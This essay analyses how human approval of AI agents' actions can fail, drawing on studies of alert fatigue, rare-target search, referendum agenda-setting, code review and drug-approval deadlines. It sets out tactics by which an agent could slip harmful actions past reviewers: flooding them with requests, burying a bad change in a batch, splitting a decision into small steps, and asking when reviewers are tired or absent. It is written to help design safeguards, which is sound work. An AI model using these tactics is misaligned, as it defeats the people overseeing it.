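An approval rate of 93% means only that q × c = 0.07. The rate would be 93% if 7% of the prompts were bad and users caught every one, or if 70% were bad and users caught one in ten. Users may also refuse sound actions, perhaps because they have changed their minds about the task, so the rate could be 93% even if they caught no bad actions.

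There is some reason to think q is small. The automated check that Anthropic built to replace the prompts blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. These actions differ from the ones users see in prompts, and the check misses some dangerous actions, but if most requests are harmless, a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The approval rate may also leave out the users most tired of being asked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which gives a newer approval rate of 97%, reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off.

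Measuring reviewers' attention requires knowing which requests are bad, so Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command in a test with 1,053 paid testers. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Improvement in the agent's work cannot explain this fall, because Anthropic planted the commands.

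This is the most direct evidence that long runs of prompts weaken review, but it has weaknesses. Anthropic does not say that it randomised how many prompts came before the dangerous one, and testers who clicked quickly throughout may have been more likely to reach 50. The testers were working in a test environment, with no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic was justifying its decision to replace manual approval. About five testers in six approved the command even early in a session, so a long run of prompts was not the main cause of their inattention.

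Research on medical alerts gives a reason to distinguish habituation from overload. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary-care clinicians at health centres in and around New York over three and a half years. The clinicians' record system showed them about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations that were due. With each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient was associated with a further 10% drop in acceptance.

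However, clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders, and acceptance showed no sign of declining over time. Of six reminders introduced during the study, only one had acceptance that peaked early and then fell. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients seen late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Ancker and colleagues cite a trial in which responses to another kind of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so habituation may depend on the setting. Their own results suggest that crowding and repetition do more harm than long exposure.

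Clinicians were also more likely to dismiss a repeated reminder if they had dismissed it the first time (87.9%) than if they had accepted it (51.9%). This could be because the patient's situation had not changed. But if people tend to carry over their first answer, an agent could get approval for a harmless request, send many similar ones, and then send one that differs in an important detail.

Applying these findings to reviewers of an agent's actions takes some care, because an inattentive reviewer approves the request, while an inattentive clinician dismisses the alert and carries on. Many of the dismissals were also probably correct, and Ancker and colleagues could not count the mistaken ones. They measured responsiveness, which is related to the catch rate but not the same.

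### Rare targets

Suppose one of the agent's four consequential actions is bad. If the agent sends the reviewer only those four, one in four of her items is bad. If it asks about all 400 of its actions, the proportion falls to one in 400, and to one in 1,200 if it adds 800 harmless requests. The agent has hidden nothing, and with enough colleagues the reviewer could still give every item six minutes, but each added harmless item gives her less reason to expect the next one to be bad.

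Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, who study visual attention, showed in 2005 that people searching images are far more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Most earlier experiments had put a target in half or all of the images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reviews later work, in which researchers found the same effect among radiologists, airport security staff and drivers, and found it hard to reduce.

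The effect can be large. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. These frequencies are for each kind of item, so by analogy, a reviewer used to watching for deleted files might still catch a deletion in a flood of items while missing a more unusual kind of harm.

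Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where cancer was common. The radiologists in the clinic had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers. The images were the same, so harder cases cannot explain the difference, though people may also try harder in a special session.

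One objection is that people often see the rare target but answer too fast. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond more quickly when targets are rare, and that letting them correct hasty answers reduced the misses. This suggests that letting reviewers withdraw an approval would help, though less so if the agent acts as soon as they click.

All of this research concerns looking at pictures. Judging whether a database command is safe requires reasoning about its consequences, so the effect could be weaker or stronger there. Each tester in Anthropic's experiment encountered a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones, and that rarity may have contributed to their poor results. The experiment didn't vary how rare dangerous commands were, so it can't confirm this.

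### When asking about everything is less safe

If extra requests weaken review of the important ones, then beyond some point, asking more should make a system less safe. Turan looked for that point in a simulation with 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which were dangerous enough to need a person's approval or an outright block. A language model gave most actions a risk score, and fixed rules handled the clear cases. Actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer and the rest ran automatically, so lowering the threshold sent the reviewer more actions.

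The reviewer never errs on the first C items. After that, each further item lowers the chance of a correct decision by two percentage points, until it reaches 20% and stays there. In symbols, the reliability on item ℓ is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With C = 25, for instance, the reviewer is right 60% of the time on item 45 and 20% of the time from item 65 onwards. If all 125 actions go to review, the reviewer has that 20% accuracy on nearly half of them.

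| Items before fatigue begins (C) | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending less than the safest share of actions for review lets through too many dangerous ones that the risk score missed, while sending more tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous actions they would have refused when rested. Turan also finds that sending fewer routine actions for review makes deliberate flooding harder, although a large enough flood still succeeds.

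As Turan acknowledges, the general shape of the results follows from the assumption about fatigue. Nobody fitted that assumption to data from real reviewers. The simulated reviewer tires with the number of items, regardless of how long each one takes, and never recovers. The actions were deliberately difficult, and one person labelled them. For these reasons, the exact percentages should not guide a real deployment. But the simulation does show that if reviewers tire in roughly this way, a rule-maker cannot assume that a request for approval at worst wastes time.

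In the simulation, a separate scoring system decides what the reviewer sees, but under many pacing rules the agent decides. An agent trying to hide a bad action could then leave it out. A rule-maker who responds to overload by telling the agent to ask less therefore has to trust the agent's judgement about what to omit.

### Conscientious agents also ask a lot

An agent that sends reviewers many requests is gaming the requirement if it does so partly because the volume weakens review. The volume alone doesn't show this. An agent that sends 400 requests may be doing what its overseers hoped. If it is unsure what they want and cares about getting it right, it has good reason to ask often, and a corrigible agent is supposed to keep people informed.

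Training can also lead an agent to ask too often without any intent to overload reviewers. Suppose developers penalise an agent for harm it causes without approval, but not for needless questions. Every request then protects the agent from a penalty, while the burden falls on the reviewer. The agent will learn to ask about nearly everything, and would learn this even if the reviewer never tired. The overload is a side effect of a badly chosen reward.

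A rule-maker can learn more from how the volume of requests changes, for example by comparing days with consequential actions to similar days without them. If harmless requests increase only on days with consequential actions, they may be serving as cover. The jobs compared have to be similar, because some consequential work involves many small steps. Moving a database to a new server might require fifty routine checks around one dangerous command.

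Another test is to tell the agent that its reviewer can handle only 40 careful checks a day and ask which requests matter most. A conscientious agent has good reason to rank them honestly, because it wants the reviewer to see the important ones. An agent that benefits from the flood might rank them badly or argue that all 400 are essential. The test is imperfect because a capable agent could recognise it and behave well, and an honest but weak agent could rank badly through ignorance.

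Too many items overload the reviewer whether the agent is gaming the requirement or being conscientious, so the rule-maker has to reduce the volume before knowing the cause. The cause still matters afterward, because only a conscientious agent can be expected to use the reviewer's time well once it knows the limit.

### Why a cap on requests moves the problem into their size

The obvious response to flooding is to cap the number of requests. Suppose the agent has A actions to complete, the reviewer has T minutes, and the cap allows R requests. If the agent and reviewer divide things evenly, each request gets T/R minutes and contains A/R actions. The time for each action is therefore

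(T/R) ÷ (A/R) = T/A.

The result does not depend on R, so the forty equal groups gained nothing from the cap. On the illustrative curve, the catch rate stays at 18% however many requests the agent sends. A cap raises the catch rate only if someone divides the work or the time unevenly in favour of the consequential actions, as in the schedule that gives each consequential action its own request.

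A cap reduces how often a reviewer has to click, which could slow habituation, but people do not necessarily decide better when they see fewer prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which users wrote rules beforehand about what an agent could do, what it had to ask about and what it must never do. These users saw fewer prompts about actions that went beyond the task than users of the other designs did, yet they approved more of those actions. They had approved 133 of the 148 such actions that the agent carried out.

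A rule-maker might also cap the number of actions in each request. The agent can then make each action larger by putting ten commands into one script or joining them on a single line. Anthropic's automated check treats a chain of joined commands as a single action, which makes sense for judging their combined effect. If the cap counted actions the same way, an agent could submit a whole day's work as one item, and the reviewer would have just as much to read.

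## Grouping actions so that the consequential one is buried

Batching means putting several actions into one request, and it can get a bad action approved in two ways. In dilution, the reviewer does not notice it among the others. In forced choice, she notices it and would refuse it on its own, but approves it because she wants the other actions and can only accept or refuse the whole request.

Suppose an agent asks for a single approval of eleven changes to an online shop. Ten are repairs, and the eleventh stops the shop recording who logs in. One reviewer skims the list and approves it, missing the eleventh change because the repairs dilute it. Another reads every line and dislikes the eleventh change, but approves the group anyway because customers cannot pay until the repairs go live. The log shows one approval in each case. More time would make the first reviewer more likely to catch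 the change, but it would not help the second, who has already found it. A rule-maker could tell the two cases apart by asking reviewers, soon after a sample of approvals, which action in the group worried them most.

### Take-it-or-leave-it offers

The standard model of forced choice comes from the study of local referendums. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, consider a "setter", such as a school superintendent, who makes the only spending proposal. Voters either accept it or get a fallback fixed by law, which might be last year's budget or nothing. The setter wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want, so proposes the largest budget that a majority will accept over the fallback.

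A voter might have an ideal budget of 100 and mind overspending exactly as much as underspending. If the fallback is 60, she will accept anything up to 140, so the setter proposes 140. If the fallback is zero, the setter can get 200. She can't hold out for 100, because only the setter may propose a budget. The setter gains more from controlling the proposal when the fallback is worse for the voter.

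Romer and Rosenthal analysed one vote on one level of spending, but similar reasoning applies to a package of changes. Suppose ten changes are worth +1 each to the reviewer and one is worth −6. The package is worth +4 and refusing it is worth nothing, so a reviewer who examines every change perfectly still accepts it, and her catch rate for the bad change is zero. If she could vote on each change separately, she would approve ten, refuse one and end up with +10.

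More generally, let the good changes be worth G in total, let the bad one cost h, and let refusal leave her with F. She accepts when

G − h ≥ F,

so the agent can attach any harm up to G − F. In the example that limit is 10. If refusing also means missing a deadline, so that F = −3, the limit rises to 13. An agent can therefore get a worse action through by attaching more good work to it, or by asking when refusal has become expensive.

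The reviewer does better if she can send the package back and ask for it again without the eleventh change. If the delay lowers her payoff by d, she ends up with 10 − d, which is more than 4 when d is below 6. But a pacing rule can make d large. Under a cap of 40 requests a day, the corrected package uses up another request, and if the agent has none left, the repairs wait until the next day. The rule-maker could exempt resubmissions from the cap if only the reviewer can ask for them. Otherwise, the agent could flood her with them.

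Romer and Rosenthal found that most voters may be better off if the setter can raise some tax without asking them. When every tax needs their approval, a "no" vote leaves the schools without money, and the setter can use that threat to win a very large budget. A reviewer who has to approve everything is in a similar position, because refusing may stop the agent's work. If routine work continues whatever she decides, she has less to lose by refusing. This is a reason, besides saving reviewer time, to require approval only before consequential actions.

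The model simplifies even politics. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, wrote that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". An agent will rarely know exactly what a reviewer values, and a reviewer who feels cornered can be stricter later or complain to the agent's developers. However, an agent that learns from approvals could find roughly the limit of what the reviewer will approve without knowing her values.

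### Bulk approval at an insurer

A 2023 ProPublica investigation described bulk approval at the American health insurer Cigna. The company's PxDx system uses software to compare the code for a test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flag those that don't match. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, but former employees reported that Cigna's doctors signed these rejections in batches without seeing the patient's records. A former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty took ten seconds. Company documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that time.

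Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. In a fuller reply, Cigna (2023) said that it automatically pays 94% of the claims subject to this review, that the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match. It added that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, and that denials under the process make up less than 1% of all its claims.

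These replies suggest limits on the harm the system could do, but they do not explain how anyone could review a mismatch in 1.2 seconds. The 94% figure is irrelevant, because the claims that software pays automatically never reach a doctor. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge let a class action proceed but held that the six named plaintiffs had not properly stated a claim for denial of benefits. The case is still undecided, and the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gives 30 November 2027 as the trial date.

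If ProPublica's account is right, a rule requiring a doctor's decision led to hundreds of thousands of signatures and very little review. Nobody has published the share of those denials that were wrong, so we don't know what share of the errors the doctors caught. Doctors who had no patient records in front of them would probably have caught few errors even if they had signed the denials one at a time, so grouping may not have been the main problem.

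### Size and mixed content in code changes

Software gives better evidence on grouping, because each pull request is a group of changes that a reviewer judges together. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects in *Does Order Matter?*. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%, so the odds roughly halve when a change grows from two files to ten. Larger groups seem to dilute the reviewer's attention to each file.

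The number of comments is a poor measure of the share of problems reviewers catch, though, and files that later needed bug fixes had received slightly more comments. Rahman and colleagues also checked whether the next change to each file was a bug fix. This was true of more than 60% of files in pull requests of two or three files, 35.1% in pull requests of ten files, and more than 59% in the largest pull requests. They suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones spread their attention too thinly. The overall association was weak, and people use small and large changes for different jobs, so the results don't show that ten files is a safe size.

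A reviewer's attention also varies within a group of actions. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment with 106 participants in which people were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so an agent can partly control when the reviewer reaches a new file by choosing its name.

Mixing unrelated changes in one request does not seem to greatly reduce the number of defects reviewers find. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 28 developers reviewed the same code with three planted defects. Half received a new feature and a restructuring of existing code in one request, and half received them separately. The group with the mixed request found 20 defects and the other group found 17, which is not a significant difference. The mixed request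 produced more false alarms, six compared with one. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could only have detected a large effect. A typical review took about fourteen minutes, so the results are weak evidence about a request that contains a day's work.

Programmers call a group of unrelated or loosely related changes "tangled". *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection* (2026) describes such changes as difficult to understand and revert, so tangling can also make a mistake harder to undo once the reviewer has approved it.

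Pull requests made with coding agents serve more than one purpose more often than those people make alone. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) classified merged pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in early 2025 and found that 39.9% had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of those the same developers made without it. But the most common combinations paired a new feature, bug fix or restructuring with its tests, which most reviewers would want to see together, so a high rate of mixed requests is weak evidence that agents are burying consequential changes.

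### Splitting one large decision

An agent can also do the reverse and split one large decision into steps that each look too small to refuse. Suppose a reviewer would never give an agent full control of a payment system. The agent asks to read payment records, then to correct typing errors in them, then to issue small refunds, and then to raise the refund limit. Each request extends the agent's access only modestly, and nobody decides whether the agent should have full control.

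An agent can exploit the way busy reviewers ration their attention by splitting an action into smaller steps. If a reviewer properly checks only requests whose expected harm looks greater than 2, she will check an action with an expected harm of 6, but not the same action split into four steps of 1.5 each.

Early approvals can also make refusing later requests worse for the reviewer. Suppose an agent plans to replace a database with a bad one. Keeping the old database is worth 0, the replacement is worth −6, and having no database is worth −8, so the reviewer would refuse the plan if she saw all of it. The agent first asks only to shut down the old database, and she agrees because she expects a good replacement. When the agent then proposes the bad one, she accepts because −6 is better than −8. If she can restart the old database, she can refuse and return to 0.

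*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a proposer who makes a series of offers, adapting each to the policy left in place by earlier votes. Under a condition on preferences that holds in many realistic settings, the proposer gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting policy, even though the voters anticipate what she will do. Different majorities can support different steps. The result would not carry over to a single reviewer with settled preferences, who would have no reason to leave the outcome she likes best, but it is more worrying when an agent needs approval from only a majority of several reviewers.

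A limit on group size encourages agents to split tasks across requests, and sometimes requires it. If a request may contain at most ten actions, an agent that needs 30 steps to move a database has to send at least three requests. A conscientious agent would attach the whole plan to each request, but an agent gaming the limit can choose where to split the task, for example by putting an irreversible step in one request and the step that shows why it is dangerous in the next. The rule-maker can't treat splitting itself as suspicious, because the rule made it necessary. Limits on the harm of each request have the same weakness, as in the simulation described earlier, where agents made individually permitted payments that together broke a spending cap.

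Agents may learn to split their work into smaller requests even when no rule limits a request's size. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) notes that most open-source projects set no maximum size for a review. Yet *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that reviewers were less likely to merge larger changes by agents, even after controlling for the agent and the reviewers' level of engagement. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that unmerged agent changes tended to be larger and to touch more files. If developers reward agents for merged work, training may favour smaller requests. For code, this somewhat weakens the earlier concern that training on approvals would favour large groups of actions.

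Smaller requests are often an improvement, and reviewers may be right to reject larger ones, which could be worse. Making requests smaller becomes gaming only when the agent divides its work in a way that hides a decision. There appears to be no published test of whether agents do this in response to a size limit.

Showing the reviewer the cumulative effect of the steps so far, as well as the latest step, partly remedies this. YoloFS, the experimental file system presented in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, holds back an agent's changes and shows the user the net difference from the original files. With a similar display, the reviewer of the payment system would see on the fourth request that the agent had gone from no access to control over refunds.

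### What makes a group helpful

Grouping can also help the reviewer, which is why Mitchell and colleagues recommend whole-unit review. Suppose an agent renames a database column and corrects the twelve programs that use it. In separate requests, the renaming looks like a mistake that breaks all twelve programs, and the corrections look arbitrary. If the reviewer sees all thirteen changes together, she can ask whether the agent has corrected every program that uses the column, which she could hardly do from separate requests. Mitchell and colleagues add that an organisation can also require another person to review the consequential actions.

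So a rule-maker needs a way to allow groups like this one while forbidding groups that bury a consequential action. One option is to require that the actions in a group share a purpose. Most American state constitutions contain a comparable rule that limits each bill to a single subject. It is meant to stop legislators from attaching an unpopular measure to a popular one, or from combining several proposals that each have only minority support into a package that a majority will pass.

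"Transport" might count as one subject or as fifty, so whoever enforces the rule has to decide how broad a subject can be. John Matsusaka and Richard Hasen studied court rulings on ballot initiatives and found that, where courts enforced the rule aggressively, judges' votes depended heavily on whether they were likely to favour the measure politically. An agent could similarly describe almost any collection of actions as "preparing the release".

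Grouping actions by common purpose also fails in less contrived cases. Denials of fifty claims with mismatched codes share a purpose, but whether each denial is right depends on a different patient's records. A new feature and its tests arguably have two purposes, but they belong in the same group. Someone other than the agent could group the actions. *AtomicCommitBench* (2026) tests whether coding agents can divide one merged change into a coherent series of smaller ones. But even perfect sorting by purpose would leave a consequential action in the same group as the routine actions that serve the same purpose.

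Reversibility is a more useful test. YoloFS lets changes to files accumulate for one review at the end, since the user can still discard them. But it asks the user before the agent reads a sensitive file, because reading cannot be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as they did with the usual approval prompts, and they interrupted the user less. The rule has to give each irreversible action its own request, or at least its own decision. If it only required the actions in a group to be equally reversible, an agent could still group ten permanent deletions. Separating irreversible actions prevents the worst burying, but an agent could still bury harmful actions that the user could undo if she noticed them. YoloFS also covers only files, so it cannot recall an email or a payment.

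The right to refuse one part directly addresses forced choice. In the package example, it raises the reviewer's result from +4 to +10. It doesn't help with dilution, because she has to notice the bad change before she can reject it. Governors in most American states have this kind of right, the line-item veto, which lets them remove single items from a spending bill and sign the rest. Congress gave the president a version of this power in 1996, but the Supreme Court struck it down two years later.

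The evidence on the veto's effects is mixed. In 1988, Douglas Holtz-Eakin compared state budgets and found that the veto had no systematic long-run effect on spending, although it mattered in some political circumstances. Legislators may anticipate the veto and write their bills differently. Total spending is also an imperfect measure, because a governor could remove many bad items without changing the total much.

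Letting reviewers strike out parts of a request causes problems of its own if the parts are too small. In 2023, Wisconsin's governor, Tony Evers, used his veto to delete digits and a hyphen from a reference to the 2024–25 school year, which extended an increase in school funding until the year 2425. The state's supreme court upheld the veto. A reviewer could make a similar change by accident. If she strikes out a backup but leaves the deletion that was supposed to follow it, she makes the request more dangerous.

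The reviewer therefore needs to know which parts depend on each other, and an agent that wants a bad change approved has a reason to exaggerate the dependence or create it. It could write the ten repairs to the online shop so that they work only when the login record is off. With code, the rule-maker can check part of this without trusting the agent, by applying the ten repairs without the eleventh change and running the shop's tests. If the tests pass, the reviewer has good reason to insist on deciding on the eleventh change separately. If they fail, she still has to find out whether the repairs really needed that change or the agent wrote them to need it.

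## Asking when reviewers are inattentive

Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's appointments to a new system, and the last step is to shut down the old one permanently. A few hundred appointments failed to copy. An attentive reviewer who knew both systems would notice this and refuse to approve the shutdown, so the agent's chance of approval depends partly on when it asks.

The agent could ask for approval at the end of a long shift, when the reviewer is tired and skims the report. It could ask an hour before the old system's licence expires, when refusing means paying for another year. It could wait until the database administrator is on holiday and the stand-in is a manager who reads every line but doesn't know how many appointments there should be. Or it could ask after the clinics have used the new system on trial for two weeks, when going back would mean re-entering all their new bookings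 by hand.

The tired reviewer and the manager both miss the fault. Rest would help the reviewer but not the manager, who lacks the knowledge to spot it. The expiring licence and the two weeks of bookings work differently, because the reviewer may notice the missing appointments and still approve the shutdown. In the earlier model of take-it-or-leave-it offers, the licence and the bookings both lower F, the value of what she is left with if she refuses.

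If a rule requires approval only before irreversible actions, an agent can do any amount of reversible work first and easily ask too late. A clinic can easily undo one booking on the day it was made, but undoing two weeks of bookings is much harder. The reviewer then gets the first chance to refuse when refusing is least attractive. An agent can cause this unintentionally by working fast and asking at the end.

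### Waiting periods and silence

A minimum wait protects people only if somebody reads the announcement before the wait ends. Suppose an agent must announce each consequential action twelve hours ahead, and its reviewer works from nine to five, Monday to Friday. If the agent announces an action at six on Friday evening, it can act at six on Saturday morning without breaking the rule, before anyone has read the announcement.

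The reviewer is away for 16 hours on each of four weeknights and for 64 hours over the weekend. A wait of w hours falls entirely within her absence if it starts in the first 16 − w hours of a weeknight or the first 64 − w hours of the weekend.

| Minimum wait | Hours per week in which an announcement goes unseen until too late | Share of the week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 123 | 73% |
| 12 hours | 68 | 40% |
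| 24 hours | 40 | 24% |
| 64 hours | 0 | 0% |

With a twelve-hour wait, an agent that announced actions at random times would avoid review 40% of the time, and one that chose its times could always avoid it. A 64-hour wait would prevent this except when a public holiday lengthens the weekend, but it would make the agent useless for urgent work. Counting only the reviewer's working hours toward the wait is more sensible, though she may spend those hours on other requests.

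Whether silence helps the agent depends on the default. Let p be the probability that someone reads a request in time, and c the catch rate when someone does. If unanswered requests go ahead, a bad action gets through with probability

1 − p × c.

If unanswered requests count as refused, the probability is

p × (1 − c).

With c = 0.8, reducing p from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the probability that a bad action gets through from 28% to 92% when silence means approval, and lowers it from 18% to 2% when silence means refusal. An agent trying to get a bad action through therefore benefits from an absent reviewer under the first rule, but under the second it does best with a reviewer who answers without looking.

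Refusal by default also stops sound work when nobody answers. A manager who finds the agent idle every Monday may appoint a stand-in to keep it moving, and the stand-in may approve things he doesn't understand. Stopping can also do harm, for instance when the agent is halfway through moving the appointments and neither system is complete.

### What the choice of time is worth

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of bad actions in the first half of her day and 50% in the second. If she stayed fresh all day, she would miss 20 out of 100 bad actions. Because she tires, she misses an average of 35 if the agent sends its requests at random times, and 50 if it saves them all for the second half. Ordinary tiredness therefore accounts for 15 of the 30 additional misses, and the agent's timing for the other 15.

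The agent can send every consequential request in the second half of the day, so it doesn't need to identify which of its actions are bad. If many requests move to those hours, the queue grows and the catch rate may fall below 50%.

Timing can also mislead an organisation about its catch rate. If it plants known errors evenly through the day, it will measure a rate of 65%, while reviewers catch only 50% of the errors in the agent's real requests. To get the right figure, it has to plant errors at the times of day when consequential requests arrive.

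An agent could discover the pattern from approvals alone, given enough of them. If one consequential request in four is bad and the reviewer never refuses a sound one, she approves 80% of them in the first half of the day and 87.5% in the second. By a standard statistical calculation, the agent would need about 375 requests from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, which would take about nine months of working days at four requests a day. A thousand copies of the agent, with their approvals pooled for training, would produce enough data within a day.

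### Drug approvals before deadlines

Drug regulators have months for each decision, but their approvals still bunch at predictable times. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers thousands of approvals from the US, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, going back to 1980. Nearly 19% came in December, when an even spread would put about 8% there. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, in the week before Thanksgiving (only in the US) and before Lunar New Year (only in the Asian countries).

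The regulators' formal targets are for how long each application takes, so they would not produce these surges. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers try to finish pending applications before a natural break. Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported adverse effects than drugs approved at other times, after adjusting for disease and year. The US estimate is about twice its standard error, so it is less certain than the European one.

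The US pattern remained after Cohen and colleagues adjusted for market size, which matters because popular drugs attract more reports. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, which counts against the idea that regulators leave the hardest cases until last. In years when a larger share of approvals came in December, the drugs approved that month had more reported adverse effects each.

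Cohen and colleagues suggest that hurried regulators lean towards approving drugs rather than rejecting them because people judge regulators by how many drugs they approve, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. A reviewer may lean the same way if her manager counts how much of the agent's work she clears.

Drug companies don't seem to exploit the December rush. A US company that wanted a December decision would apply in February for a standard ten-month review, or in June for a six-month priority review. Drugs submitted on that schedule had no more adverse effects than others. But a company applies rarely and cannot be sure how long its review will take. An agent may send hundreds of requests a day and get answers within minutes, so it has a much better chance to learn when review is weak.

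Formal deadlines may weaken review too. Under a 1992 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects fees from drug companies and in return commits to review deadlines. In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors reported that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had severe safety problems (a withdrawal or a prominent "black box" warning on the label), compared with 3% of other drugs.

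The FDA then pointed out mistakes in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226. The first rate was then three times the second, down from nearly five times. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few corrections can change the result a lot.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied a longer period. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a pending one in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the approval rate fell sharply after the deadline. Among 337 drugs of all kinds, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety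 withdrawal.

Drugs with doubtful evidence may take longer to review, so the decision on them comes near the deadline. To check this, Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved near the deadline with drugs approved at a similar stage of review before the law, and the results still supported their finding. Other researchers have questioned how robust the original 2008 result was, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

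Carpenter and colleagues attribute the haste to the different consequences the agency faces for missing a deadline and for making a poor decision. Anyone can see a missed deadline, and too many of them put the FDA's fee income at risk, while the harm to the agency from a poor decision is uncertain and emerges slowly. A pacing rule could create the same imbalance if it required reviewers to answer within an hour to keep the agent useful. An agent that could see a reviewer's queue might then send a difficult request when many of her other answers were due.

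### Bad news on Fridays

Company managers choose when to announce their earnings, which makes them a closer comparison to an agent that chooses when to ask. DellaVigna and Pollet (2008), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, studied 143,583 announcements from 1995 to 2006. Compared with announcements on other weekdays, Friday announcements had a 15% smaller initial effect on share prices, a 70% larger delayed effect, and 8% lower trading volume. An earlier version of the paper, *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, also reported that Friday announcements were 45% more likely to disappoint.

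Their model explains why some managers would choose Friday. A manager who wants a high share price now will release news when investors are distracted if the news is bad enough, but one who cares only about the later price gains nothing from this, because investors catch up. An agent that earns its reward at the moment of approval has the same incentive as the first manager. However, investors can correct a price the following week, while a reviewer may not be able to undo what she approved.

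Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday Announcements Special?*, summarises work with Roni Michaely and Amir Rubin that disputes the Friday effect, the idea that Friday announcements get a weaker response because people are distracted. They compared firms that had made at least one Friday announcement with firms that never had, using the other four weekdays. If distraction explained the weak response, the two groups should have looked alike from Monday to Thursday. But the Friday announcers got a weaker response on every weekday, and their Friday announcements did no worse than their others, so something about the firms rather than the day seemed to explain the result.

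The dispute isn't fully settled for earnings. *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?* (Chapple, Duong and Truong, 2021) finds no Friday inattention in Australia but describes earnings as an exception to the corrected US result.

A rule-maker could make the same mistake with a request log. Suppose one agent handles routine refunds and usually asks for approval in the afternoon, while another changes production code and asks in the morning. Reviewers will probably approve more in the afternoon even if their attention never varies. Comparing similar requests from the same agent at different times is safer.

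### Parole decisions before a break

Perhaps the best-known study of tired decision-makers shows how hard it is to infer inattention from the order of decisions. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. Prisoners won about 65% of cases at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a food break. The researchers suggested that judges who have made many decisions fall back on the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is.

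The order of the cases may explain some of the decline. In 2011, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and reported that prisoners without lawyers usually went last in each session. These prisoners are less likely to get parole, so the success rate would fall towards the end even if the judge never tired. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation.

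The length of the cases could also produce a decline. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge who never tires and hears cases in random order, but who puts off any case that looks too long to finish before her break. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average in the real data and unfavourable ones 5.2, so she puts off more of the cases that would succeed. With five minutes left, 12% of favourable cases would fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. If 36% of all cases deserve a favourable ruling, the share among those she can still hear is

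(0.36 × 0.12) ÷ (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%.

The success rate falls from 36% to 13% even though she decides cases the same way. The longer cases then come first after the break, which raises the success rate at the start of the next session.

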